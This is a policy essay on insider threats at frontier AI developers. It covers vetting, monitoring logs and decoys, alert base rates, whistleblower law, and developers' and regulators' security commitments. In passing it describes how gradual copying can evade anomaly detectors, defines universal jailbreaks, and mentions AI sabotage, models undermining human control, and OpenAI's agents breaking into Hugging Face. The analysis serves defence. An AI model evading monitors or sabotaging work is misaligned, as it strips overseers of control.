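One of the paper's examples is a scheme in which North Korean operatives got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Careful identity checks should catch many such applicants. Another is Linwei Ding, who the paper says stole for China's benefit, though his espionage convictions no longer stand. Ding began copying files years after he joined Google, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing.

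For this reason, Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. If a company vets staff every five years and an employee falls into debt at a random time, the next check comes two and a half years later on average, compared with six months if it vets them every year. An annual review might have led Google to ask Ding about outside jobs, though he could have lied.

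Executives need repeated vetting as much as engineers do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledged an affair that month with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned, but the company reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. An affair is not evidence of corruption, but repeated vetting should reveal such a relationship, and few people inside a company can question its chief executive about one.

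Even thorough vetting misses some insider threats. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects security failures from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, banks and other guarded places. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, passed lie detector tests.

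Vetting offers even less protection against threats to staff. In 2004 a gang stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the gang kidnapped both their families. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part, but a court acquitted him. A developer can prepare for coercion by giving staff with sensitive access a duress code, a second password that seems to work normally but silently alerts security.

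### What a private employer may ask

American law stops private employers from copying the clearance process in full. An employer that buys a background report must get the applicant's written permission, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. Employers cannot ask about disabilities or medical history before making a conditional job offer. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests. They can ask existing staff to take one only in narrow circumstances, such as an investigation into a specific theft.

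California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, sets further limits. Most employers there must make a conditional offer before they ask about criminal convictions. They usually cannot check an applicant's credit history, but the law exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, so an AI developer could probably check whether a researcher has heavy debts. In the European Union, a company can process criminal records only under official control or where a law specifically authorises it.

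A company can generally ask about outside jobs, investments and conflicts of interest if it asks everyone in similar roles the same questions. These may be the most useful questions against bribery, because the company can dismiss an engineer for lying about a consulting contract with a customer even if it cannot prove that the contract was a bribe.

### Whether nationality should count

Employers may ask whether an applicant has the right to work in the United States, but federal law forbids them from rejecting anyone because of national origin. They generally cannot prefer citizens either, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules complicate screening, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that it had demanded unnecessary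 documents from lawful permanent residents during export checks.

People who want to give nationality some weight point out that a state can threaten relatives living within its borders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires citizens to assist intelligence work. An engineer with parents in Shanghai may therefore be easier to coerce than an equally honest one with parents in Ohio.

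The murder of Indira Gandhi by two of her Sikh bodyguards strongly supports this side. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because it would have damaged her reputation as a secular leader. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals solely for personal or political reasons.

However, a rule based on nationality excludes many honest people for each corrupt one it stops. Suppose five of a developer's 5,000 employees are corrupt, and 1,000 of the 5,000 come from a country that worries the security team. If people from that country are four times as likely to be corrupt as the others, they account for about half of the five. Excluding all 1,000 from sensitive work would penalise about 997 honest people and leave the other half of the corrupt employees in place.

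Extending formal US clearances to AI developers could also shut a large part of the workforce out of the most sensitive research, because non-citizens receive them only in rare cases. According to a 2022 count by MacroPolo, an American think tank, 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens, but many have not. A tailored check would not have to exclude non-citizens.

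Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. Prosecutors accused Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, of taking classified weapons designs to share with China. They never proved it, and the judge apologised to him for how he had been treated. Lee had broken security rules, but he said he copied the files to make consulting work easier after he left. Colleagues who see a case like this may decide never to tell security about an approach from abroad, especially if they are the people a foreign intelligence service is most likely to target.

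Fear of appearing prejudiced can also do harm. In 2009, Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a US Army base. Over several years before the attack, he had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors. Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. But Hasan's statements would have been alarming from anyone, and the officers could have acted on them without considering his religion.

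A reasonable policy would ask everyone with sensitive access about foreign jobs, foreign payments and relatives whom a state could threaten. It would help those with vulnerable relatives report pressure without losing their jobs. This only partly answers the argument about coercion, since an engineer whose parents are in danger may not trust an employer's promises. For a few of the most sensitive roles, a developer may decide the risk is too high, but it can base that decision on the person's circumstances and take legal advice first.

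### Logs, decoys and sweeps

Because vetting misses people, a developer also needs to know what staff do with their access. In *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005) advised companies to log and audit what employees do online and to take extra care with system administrators. The second edition (Carnegie Mellon CyLab, 2006) bases its advice on research by CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which studied insider cases with the US Secret Service.

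Administrators are a particular problem because they can often delete the record of their own actions. A company can prevent this by immediately sending each log entry to storage where entries can be added but not changed or deleted, and by having a separate team run that storage. Each entry can also contain a hash of the one before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so they would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. If the company gives the latest hash to an outside party each day, it can detect even a complete rewrite by comparing the log with that hash.

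Developers should also limit access to the logs. Robert Hanssen, a spy inside the FBI, searched the bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Developers should therefore log every search of the security records and have someone outside the security team review those searches.

Nobody can read millions of log entries, so companies use anomaly detection software. It learns what each person and their teammates normally do, scores each day's activity by how unusual it is, and sends the highest scores to an analyst. An engineer who normally opens 20 documents a day and suddenly opens 400 will stand out. If the software keeps updating its baseline, a patient thief can avoid detection by taking slightly more each time. Someone who copies 5% more each week will be copying more than 12 times as much after a year, without any sudden jump.

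A company can also plant decoy files, which are documents that nobody needs, with tempting names such as "training recipe, final", and set an alarm that goes off when someone opens one. Honest staff have little reason to open these files, so false alarms are rare. Decoys do not help against thieves who already know which files are real, such as a senior researcher who steals their own team's work or the few people who create the decoys.

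Some spying never touches the company's computers. A sweep such as the one that found the recorder at OpenAI can combine a search for radio signals with a physical search. A device that stores sound without transmitting it gives off no radio signal, so searchers also need to look behind furniture and use equipment that detects hidden electronics. Sweeps work better at irregular intervals, because an insider who knows the schedule can remove the device beforehand.

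Seals that show whether someone has opened a server or a robot's control box give weaker protection than they appear to. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in which researchers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspection detecting it. The people who carry out searches may also be corrupt. Guards were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts in one database of thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

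### Why most alerts are wrong

Corrupt employees are rare, so even an accurate test mostly flags honest people. Suppose again that five of 5,000 employees are corrupt, and that a test catches 90% of corrupt people and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average, it flags 4.5 corrupt employees and about 50 honest ones, so only about 8% of the people it flags are corrupt.

More generally, if s of N employees are corrupt, the test catches a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the proportion of alerts that are right is

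ds / (ds + f(N − s))

In this example the proportion is about 8%. A company that dismissed everyone the test flagged would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

The US National Research Council gave a similar example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a fairly accurate polygraph test. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. If they set it to fail fewer people, only 39 innocent people would fail, but eight of the spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening staff.

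The table compares these results with some variations. The figures for the decoy file and for the test's error rates are assumptions.

| Situation | Corrupt people flagged | Honest people flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 corrupt in 5,000, test as above | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Same test, but it wrongly flags only 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| Decoy file that catches 40% and wrongly flags 0.02% | 2 | 1 | 67% |
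| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10 in 10,000 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to spare the innocent, 10 in 10,000 | 2 | 39 | 5% |

The decoy finds fewer than half as many corrupt people as the first test, but an analyst can take its alerts seriously. A small security team may therefore get more from several decoys than from one sensitive detector. The team can also require a second test before it acts. If that test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both tests would flag about four corrupt people and, on average, 0.5 honest people. In practice, the mistakes are often related. An engineer who works at night because of a new baby may fail both a test for unusual hours and a test for unusual downloads.

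The calculation also assumes that the company runs the test only once. A system that wrongly flags 1% of honest staff every day would produce about 50 false alarms a day, and analysts would soon stop reading them carefully. False alarms had this effect at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, in 2012. A new detection system had been setting off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Three protesters got through four fences and hammered on the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium before anyone came, because the guards inside assumed the noise was construction work.

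An alert should lead to a discreet enquiry that can also clear the employee. Most alerts have an ordinary explanation, such as a new project, and the analyst can often confirm it without telling the employee's manager.

### How detectors perform on real staff

Many published detectors look more accurate than they would be at a company, partly because researchers test them on simulated logs. One popular set, which CERT generated, contains 1,000 imaginary employees, 70 of them malicious. On that population, the test in the example above would flag 63 malicious people and about nine honest ones, so 87% of its alerts would be right. In the earlier example, where only one employee in a thousand was corrupt, 8% of its alerts were right.

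Ted Senator and colleagues came closer to real conditions in a 2013 study, which tested a detection system on two months of activity by about 5,500 computer users at a real company. A separate team added records of simulated insider attacks to the data. The system ranked each user's activity on each day by how suspicious it looked. Malicious days were up to 65 times as common in the top 50 as in a random sample. If one user's day in every 1,000 was malicious, at most about three of those 50 would be. The study is also old and didn't test the system on real attacks.

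Recent evidence from real companies is mainly individual cases, because companies rarely publish how often their alerts are correct. For example, Google's monitoring caught Samaneh Ghandali's alleged transfers but missed Ding's uploads for more than a year. Such cases show that monitoring sometimes works, but not how many insiders it misses.

A developer can test its safeguards against insiders by having a trusted employee stage a theft. The test only works if the security team doesn't know about it in advance. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, a contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target, and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses for "outstanding" results.

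### Why colleagues notice and stay silent

The article *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on PERSEREC's research, argues for human and social-science methods over purely technological ones. Colleagues can notice things that logs do not record, such as unexplained spending or a sudden interest in another team's work.

In a CERT study of computer sabotage at critical infrastructure companies, 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, but their organisations had ignored the signs. In 92% of cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. Bunn and Sagan use these figures to argue that organisations systematically miss warnings. Bribery may be harder to notice, because an engineer can take a secret payment without being in conflict with anyone at work.

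Hasan's case shows why people may not act on even obvious signs. Removing an officer was slow and laborious, and the army was short of psychiatrists like him. His superiors knew he would soon move to another base and no longer be their responsibility. They gave him good formal evaluations, and the more detailed local files were not passed on when he moved. Two FBI-led teams had seen his emails to a foreign extremist, but each thought the other was monitoring them.

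An AI developer could easily repeat these mistakes. A manager who needs a brilliant engineer to finish a training run may put off raising concerns with the engineer, then warmly recommend them to another team. To prevent this, the company can let staff report outside their chain of command, make one named person responsible for each report, and keep security concerns on record when someone changes teams.

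Loyalty to colleagues also keeps people from reporting. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim co-workers infidels and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required his co-workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Authorities in Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

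A duty to report achieves little if reporting feels like a betrayal. People may be more willing to speak up if the usual result is help for the colleague, such as advice on debt or time off, and if they hear what happened afterwards. If five people notice something odd about an engineer and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If each has a 30% chance, this rises to 83%. The real figures may be lower, because people who know that others have noticed may leave the reporting to them.

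The company should also make it easy for employees to report themselves. The Tesla employee who reported a $1 million offer had done nothing wrong, but someone who has already accepted a small favour needs a reason to come forward. Promising not to dismiss employees who promptly confess to a minor first lapse would weaken a recruiter's threat to expose them. The promise cannot cover serious offences or prevent prosecution.

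### Legal protection for people who report

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of the law. It is therefore more useful to staff who report commercial bribery or theft of trade secrets, which are crimes, than to staff who fear a dangerous but legal model. Someone who reports a captured tester may not be protected, because the tester may not have broken any law.

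California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who report that a developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an accountant who spots a suspicious payment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

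Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter. The updates could help because hearing nothing back discourages people from reporting again. But anonymity is hard to keep when only six people know about a particular test result.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect more people. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability", such as a lapse that could let someone steal AI technology. An engineer who warned that one administrator, acting alone, could copy the model weights might therefore be protected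 even if no one had yet broken the law.

The bill also covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer this standard to California's because it does not require a catastrophe. They say a later version of the text added contractors, but Legal 500 describes contractors as already in the bill. Covering contractors matters because they may be much cheaper to bribe than employees, and the colleagues who could report them are often contractors too.

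Congress has not passed it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but that bill stalled in July when a vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, and three of the whistleblower bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so someone may well reintroduce it.

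A House proposal would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If it displaced the whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53, staff there would depend on whatever protections Congress provided instead.

### When leak controls silence honest staff

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million at stake. The company backed down after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

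These terms worked like the bond that Becker and Stigler proposed against corruption, except that they penalized honest criticism. If the engineer in the earlier example, who had $2.2 million in shares, faced a 20% chance of losing them for reporting a corrupt manager, reporting would cost $440,000 on average, while silence would cost nothing. A company that wants shares to deter bribery should therefore make staff forfeit them only for proven misconduct, and never for criticism or contact with a regulator.

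Dismissals, like contracts, can discourage staff from speaking up. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and staff who are unsure what happened may decide not to risk speaking up.

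Most of the controls in this section can also work against whistleblowers. An employee who gathers evidence of bribery may open unusual files, download more than normal and contact someone outside the company, and an anomaly detector is likely to flag all of this. Strict limits on access to information may keep a witness from confirming a suspicion. A corrupt head of security can search the logs to find out who reported them and then accuse that person of leaking. Government vetting would add another way to retaliate, because an employee who lost a clearance could lose access to their work, and American courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions.

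Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade-secret law. This would help an engineer who gave the FBI evidence of a bribe. It would do less for someone who sent the same files to a journalist, or who reported a colleague whose judgement had been captured but who had broken no law.

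A developer can reduce the conflict by running its reporting channel on systems that the security team cannot search, perhaps through an outside law firm that answers to the board. It can require two people, one of them from outside the security team, to approve any search of a named employee's records. It can also tell staff in writing which regulators they may contact without permission. Such a channel gives spies some cover, since they could claim to be gathering evidence, but investigators can check whether they sent the material to a regulator or a buyer.

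Investigators also have to allow for false reports. An outside party that cannot bribe an approver might have a corrupt colleague accuse that approver of taking bribes, in the hope that the company will appoint someone easier to influence. The company should look for independent evidence before it removes anyone, and if it must suspend the approver in the meantime, it should choose the replacement at random.

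## What developers' security commitments say about insiders

Outsiders rarely learn how well a developer's vetting, monitoring and approval rules work, so they have to judge the developer's security largely by its published commitments. Companies differ in which insiders their commitments cover. Anthropic's commitments are the most specific, but since 2025 its main security standard has excluded the employees a briber would most want to recruit.

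### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic designed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Before May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the standard should stop, so an engineer bribed by a rival was apparently in scope. In a non-binding outline from October 2024, Anthropic also planned fake model weights that would raise an alarm, simulated insider attacks by outside testers, and a programme to encourage staff to report risks.

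On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its security commitments to promise controls only against "basic insider risk". The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope. Anthropic defined a basic insider as someone with no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access, and anyone a state had compromised.

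By this definition, any engineer who can ask to use the weights for an afternoon is "sophisticated", even without a spy's training. Someone who wanted to buy the weights would look for such a person. The insiders Anthropic still promised to stop, such as an accountant or a member of the kitchen staff, would first have to break into the systems or win over a colleague. It is less clear how the standard treated staff at cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. They are not "internal employees" in the usual sense, but Anthropic promised to document how a partner's systems would meet the same criteria.

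Anthropic explains the change in the log attached to its current policy. It was concerned that many people would use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they added little to the risk. At its threshold for automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by AI systems, which does not depend on theft.

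However, the number of people who could steal a model does not reliably predict how many will eventually use it. One employee can give the weights to everybody by posting them online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic's argument works better for a bribed employee, because a buyer who has paid for a model usually wants to keep it from others. That buyer might be a government, but Anthropic expected testing to confirm that its models would add little to the harm a capable state could already do.

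This may have been true in May 2025, but it became harder to defend as the models improved. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. Anthropic feared that wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. An intelligence agency would presumably value such a model.

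Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, an announcement from later in May 2025, describes the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The standard therefore covered sophisticated outsiders but not "sophisticated" employees.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 but kept the exclusion for the protections then in force. In 2025 it had argued that protection against such insiders was unnecessary. In a February 2026 Risk Report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, it instead wrote that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This admission is more candid but also more worrying, because it would still hold if a theft by one employee became dangerous enough to matter.

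The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 is much stricter on paper. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that keep even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe. These controls would have to restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" and prevent unauthorised changes to models as well as theft.

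But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. It promises to act along these lines if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match their safeguards. Neither promise applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several developers are at a similar stage and some of them are careless.

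Anthropic (2026) plans to monitor its staff more closely. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by people or models. It describes such targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic also thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the monitoring might be ready only just in time.

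### What the other developers promise

Anthropic's competitors have published less about insiders. The table gives the position in the frameworks named, some of which the companies have since revised.

| Developer and framework | What it promised | Consequence for insiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safeguards that withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external" | Covers insiders without distinguishing between them |
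| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Security matched to RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4 | Depends on what the model can do |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Access to a high-risk model only for a core research team, with protection against theft | Fewer insiders, but no stated defence against one of the team |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Security against a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | Could cover an employee with a private buyer, but not one working for a government |

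OpenAI's wording, which Delaney and colleagues quote, is the broadest, but it gives outsiders little to test because it doesn't distinguish a curious contractor from an engineer backed by an intelligence service. Anthropic names the insiders it cannot stop, which makes it look worse in comparison but tells the public more. OpenAI may change its wording, since it is rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, which makes its approach easy to compare with others. The February 2025 version recommended SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so the security recommended for a model that could help with a biological attack was not meant to stop a bribed employee from stealing it. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added examples of safeguards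 for internal use, but the passage that Delaney and colleagues quote is about models that undermine human control.

These commitments concern theft, misuse and unauthorised changes. None deals directly with a bribed person who votes on a release, because an approver who passes a dangerous model has made an authorised decision. Anthropic's recommendation about chief executives comes closest, because a company would have to stop its most senior approver from misusing a model.

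### What RAND would require, and at what cost

RAND lists measures for each security level in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table shows the measures most directly relevant to insiders.

| Level | Measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | An insider-threat programme; attack exercises by an elite outside team that include corrupt insiders; routine sweeps for unauthorised devices | Two |
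| SL4 | A more advanced programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors and others with influence; no devices near the machines that store weights | Four |
| SL5 | Supervision of everyone who enters the place where the weights are; rigorous inspection of devices; protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material | Eight |

Anthropic's October 2024 plans included much of the SL3 list, such as the insider-threat programme, the attack exercises and the sweeps, but the company later declined to promise that ASL-3 would stop an engineer with access to the weights. A company can adopt every measure on a list and still doubt that the measures work, so nobody should treat a list of controls as a claim to have reached the matching level.

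RAND's summary of SL4 does not describe an integrity test. In one version, someone could pose as a recruiter, offer an engineer money for a small favour, and see whether the engineer reports it. This would measure what a company most needs to know, but honest staff might resent it. It would also be hard to judge an engineer who ignored the offer without reporting it, because they might have been either embarrassed or tempted. Vetting investors guards against someone gaining a hold over the company by investing in it, which background checks on employees would not reveal.

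Adding layers of security can greatly reduce the risk from a bribed engineer. Suppose each layer has a 20% chance of failing to stop the engineer, independently of the others. The engineer then gets past two layers 4% of the time, past four 0.16% of the time, and past eight less than three times in a million. But an administrator who can switch off four of the eight has to get past only the other four, so the chance rises to 0.16%. To get the full benefit of eight layers, a developer has to divide control of them among different people.

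Supervision would be fairly cheap. If 50 technicians each spend two hours a day near the machines, supervising them one to one takes 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time staff. At the $385,000 salary assumed earlier, that is about $5 million a year. Isolation would slow research far more. At SL5, weights not used to serve customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even people with approved access cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. Researchers could not easily use outside software or move results to their own computers. RAND also puts security so far ahead of keeping a service running that an engineer might not be allowed to connect a device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault.

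RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of the drawbacks and benefits varied widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If those doubts are justified, a developer could slow its research considerably and still have its model weights stolen.

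RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Specialists have since formed the SL5 Task Force to work out how developers could reach SL5. Anthropic's experience suggests that this will be slow. In May 2026, after initial discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It postponed the first phase of its long-term security projects by four and a half months and put the resources into many smaller improvements, most of which it hopes to finish by July 2027.

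### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring protection against insiders. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage by the models themselves, according to Delaney and colleagues. They must also define which attackers their security should stop, include insiders among them, and describe their security measures to the European AI Office.

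A signatory that excluded every employee with access to the weights might struggle to show that this is consistent with the Code, but the AI Office would have to challenge the exclusion. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

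California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish plans. These must explain how the developers manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. Developers must follow their published plans, but Delaney and colleagues stress that neither law sets a minimum standard for them.

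A developer could therefore comply by writing that it does not try to stop a bribed researcher with access to the weights. The laws may encourage modest promises, because a company can face a penalty for breaking an ambitious commitment but not for declining to make one. Publishing the plans still has some value, because customers, investors and journalists can compare them, and an employee who sees the company ignore its own plan has something specific to report.

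The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Developers in California must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a bribed engineer stole a developer's best model, the developer might not have to report the theft until someone used the model to hurt people.

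### What OpenAI's staff complained about

Employees' accounts give some idea of how practice compares with policy. In November 2026, Reuters reported in an article carried by NDTV that some OpenAI staff had been warning leaders and directors about lax security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the company's practices said a single repository held most of its code. Anyone who could read the code could also see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

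OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its model weights or all of its code. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can guard its weights well while letting thousands of staff see its algorithmic insights.

The repository's size and disorder used to offer some protection, because a thief would have struggled to find anything useful in it. AI agents can now search that much material. In a court filing in the Alfozan case, prosecutors allege that he used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

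Three of the people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools without anyone checking the changes. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews. Some of the complaints date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the company's security today.

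A more recent test came in July 2026. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers had broken into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees and reached internal systems, including the shared repository. Because these outsiders got in through employees' accounts, a bribed employee would not have needed to break in to reach the same systems.

In August, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. If that is right, it is a large commitment. It would also count against the argument by Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. But the reassignment came only after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company that acts after an embarrassing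 incident may lose interest once the attention fades.

### Contractors at Anthropic, and the limits of outside review

Anthropic has also had trouble with insiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that lets a program use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

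Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data, and no one has alleged a bribe. But if the contractors had no access to systems that process weights, they were "basic" insiders under Anthropic's definition, the kind it had promised to guard against. Anthropic did not strictly break that promise, which concerned theft of weights, but the case shows how much an insider can do with a powerful model without stealing it.

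Anthropic's monitoring also has gaps. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an article with the same title as the company's own document, a security commentator notes that the company's automated checks on past use of its models did not yet cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters. An insider who knew of these gaps could exploit them.

Independent reviews have mostly examined questions other than insider corruption. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, using some evidence that Anthropic had not published. These reviews show that an outside body can read confidential material and disagree in public. Neither review tested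 whether a bribed employee could get past Anthropic's controls.

The ASL-3 standard called for security audits, including tests by independent experts, but Anthropic committed to sharing the findings with management, not with the public. In July 2026 it also stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive unredacted Risk Reports. At least 200 employees must now see the full version, and the others get one with a few passages removed. This gives a bribed employee less information to sell, but it also means fewer colleagues can notice a false statement about security.

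### What a confidential report could add

The most capable models may never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appears more powerful than Mythos and that the company does not plan to release. Only insiders can use such a model, so customers and outside researchers cannot find its faults. Some insiders may also have a version without safety filters.

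Delaney and colleagues propose that developers send regulators regular reports on the internal use of their models, with a separate confidential annex on insiders. The annex would cover three things:

- Means: how much more harm an insider could do with the internal model than with public ones.
- Motive: how the company vets staff for sensitive roles, how many people have broken security rules, and how many it has flagged as a concern.
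- Opportunity: how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, whether the company logs their use, and how its defences performed when testers played an insider with a state's help.

A developer would update its report every three months, or within 14 days if a more capable model or a serious incident undermined its argument that internal use was safe. It would also have to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions. Keeping the annex confidential makes sense, because a corrupt employee could use a description of the monitoring to evade it.

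Figures on access would probably be the most useful. If a regulator learned that 900 people at one developer could copy the weights, and 30 at another, it would know where to ask questions first. The regulator couldn't tell from these numbers whether anyone is corrupt, but they are fairly easy to check against each developer's access system.

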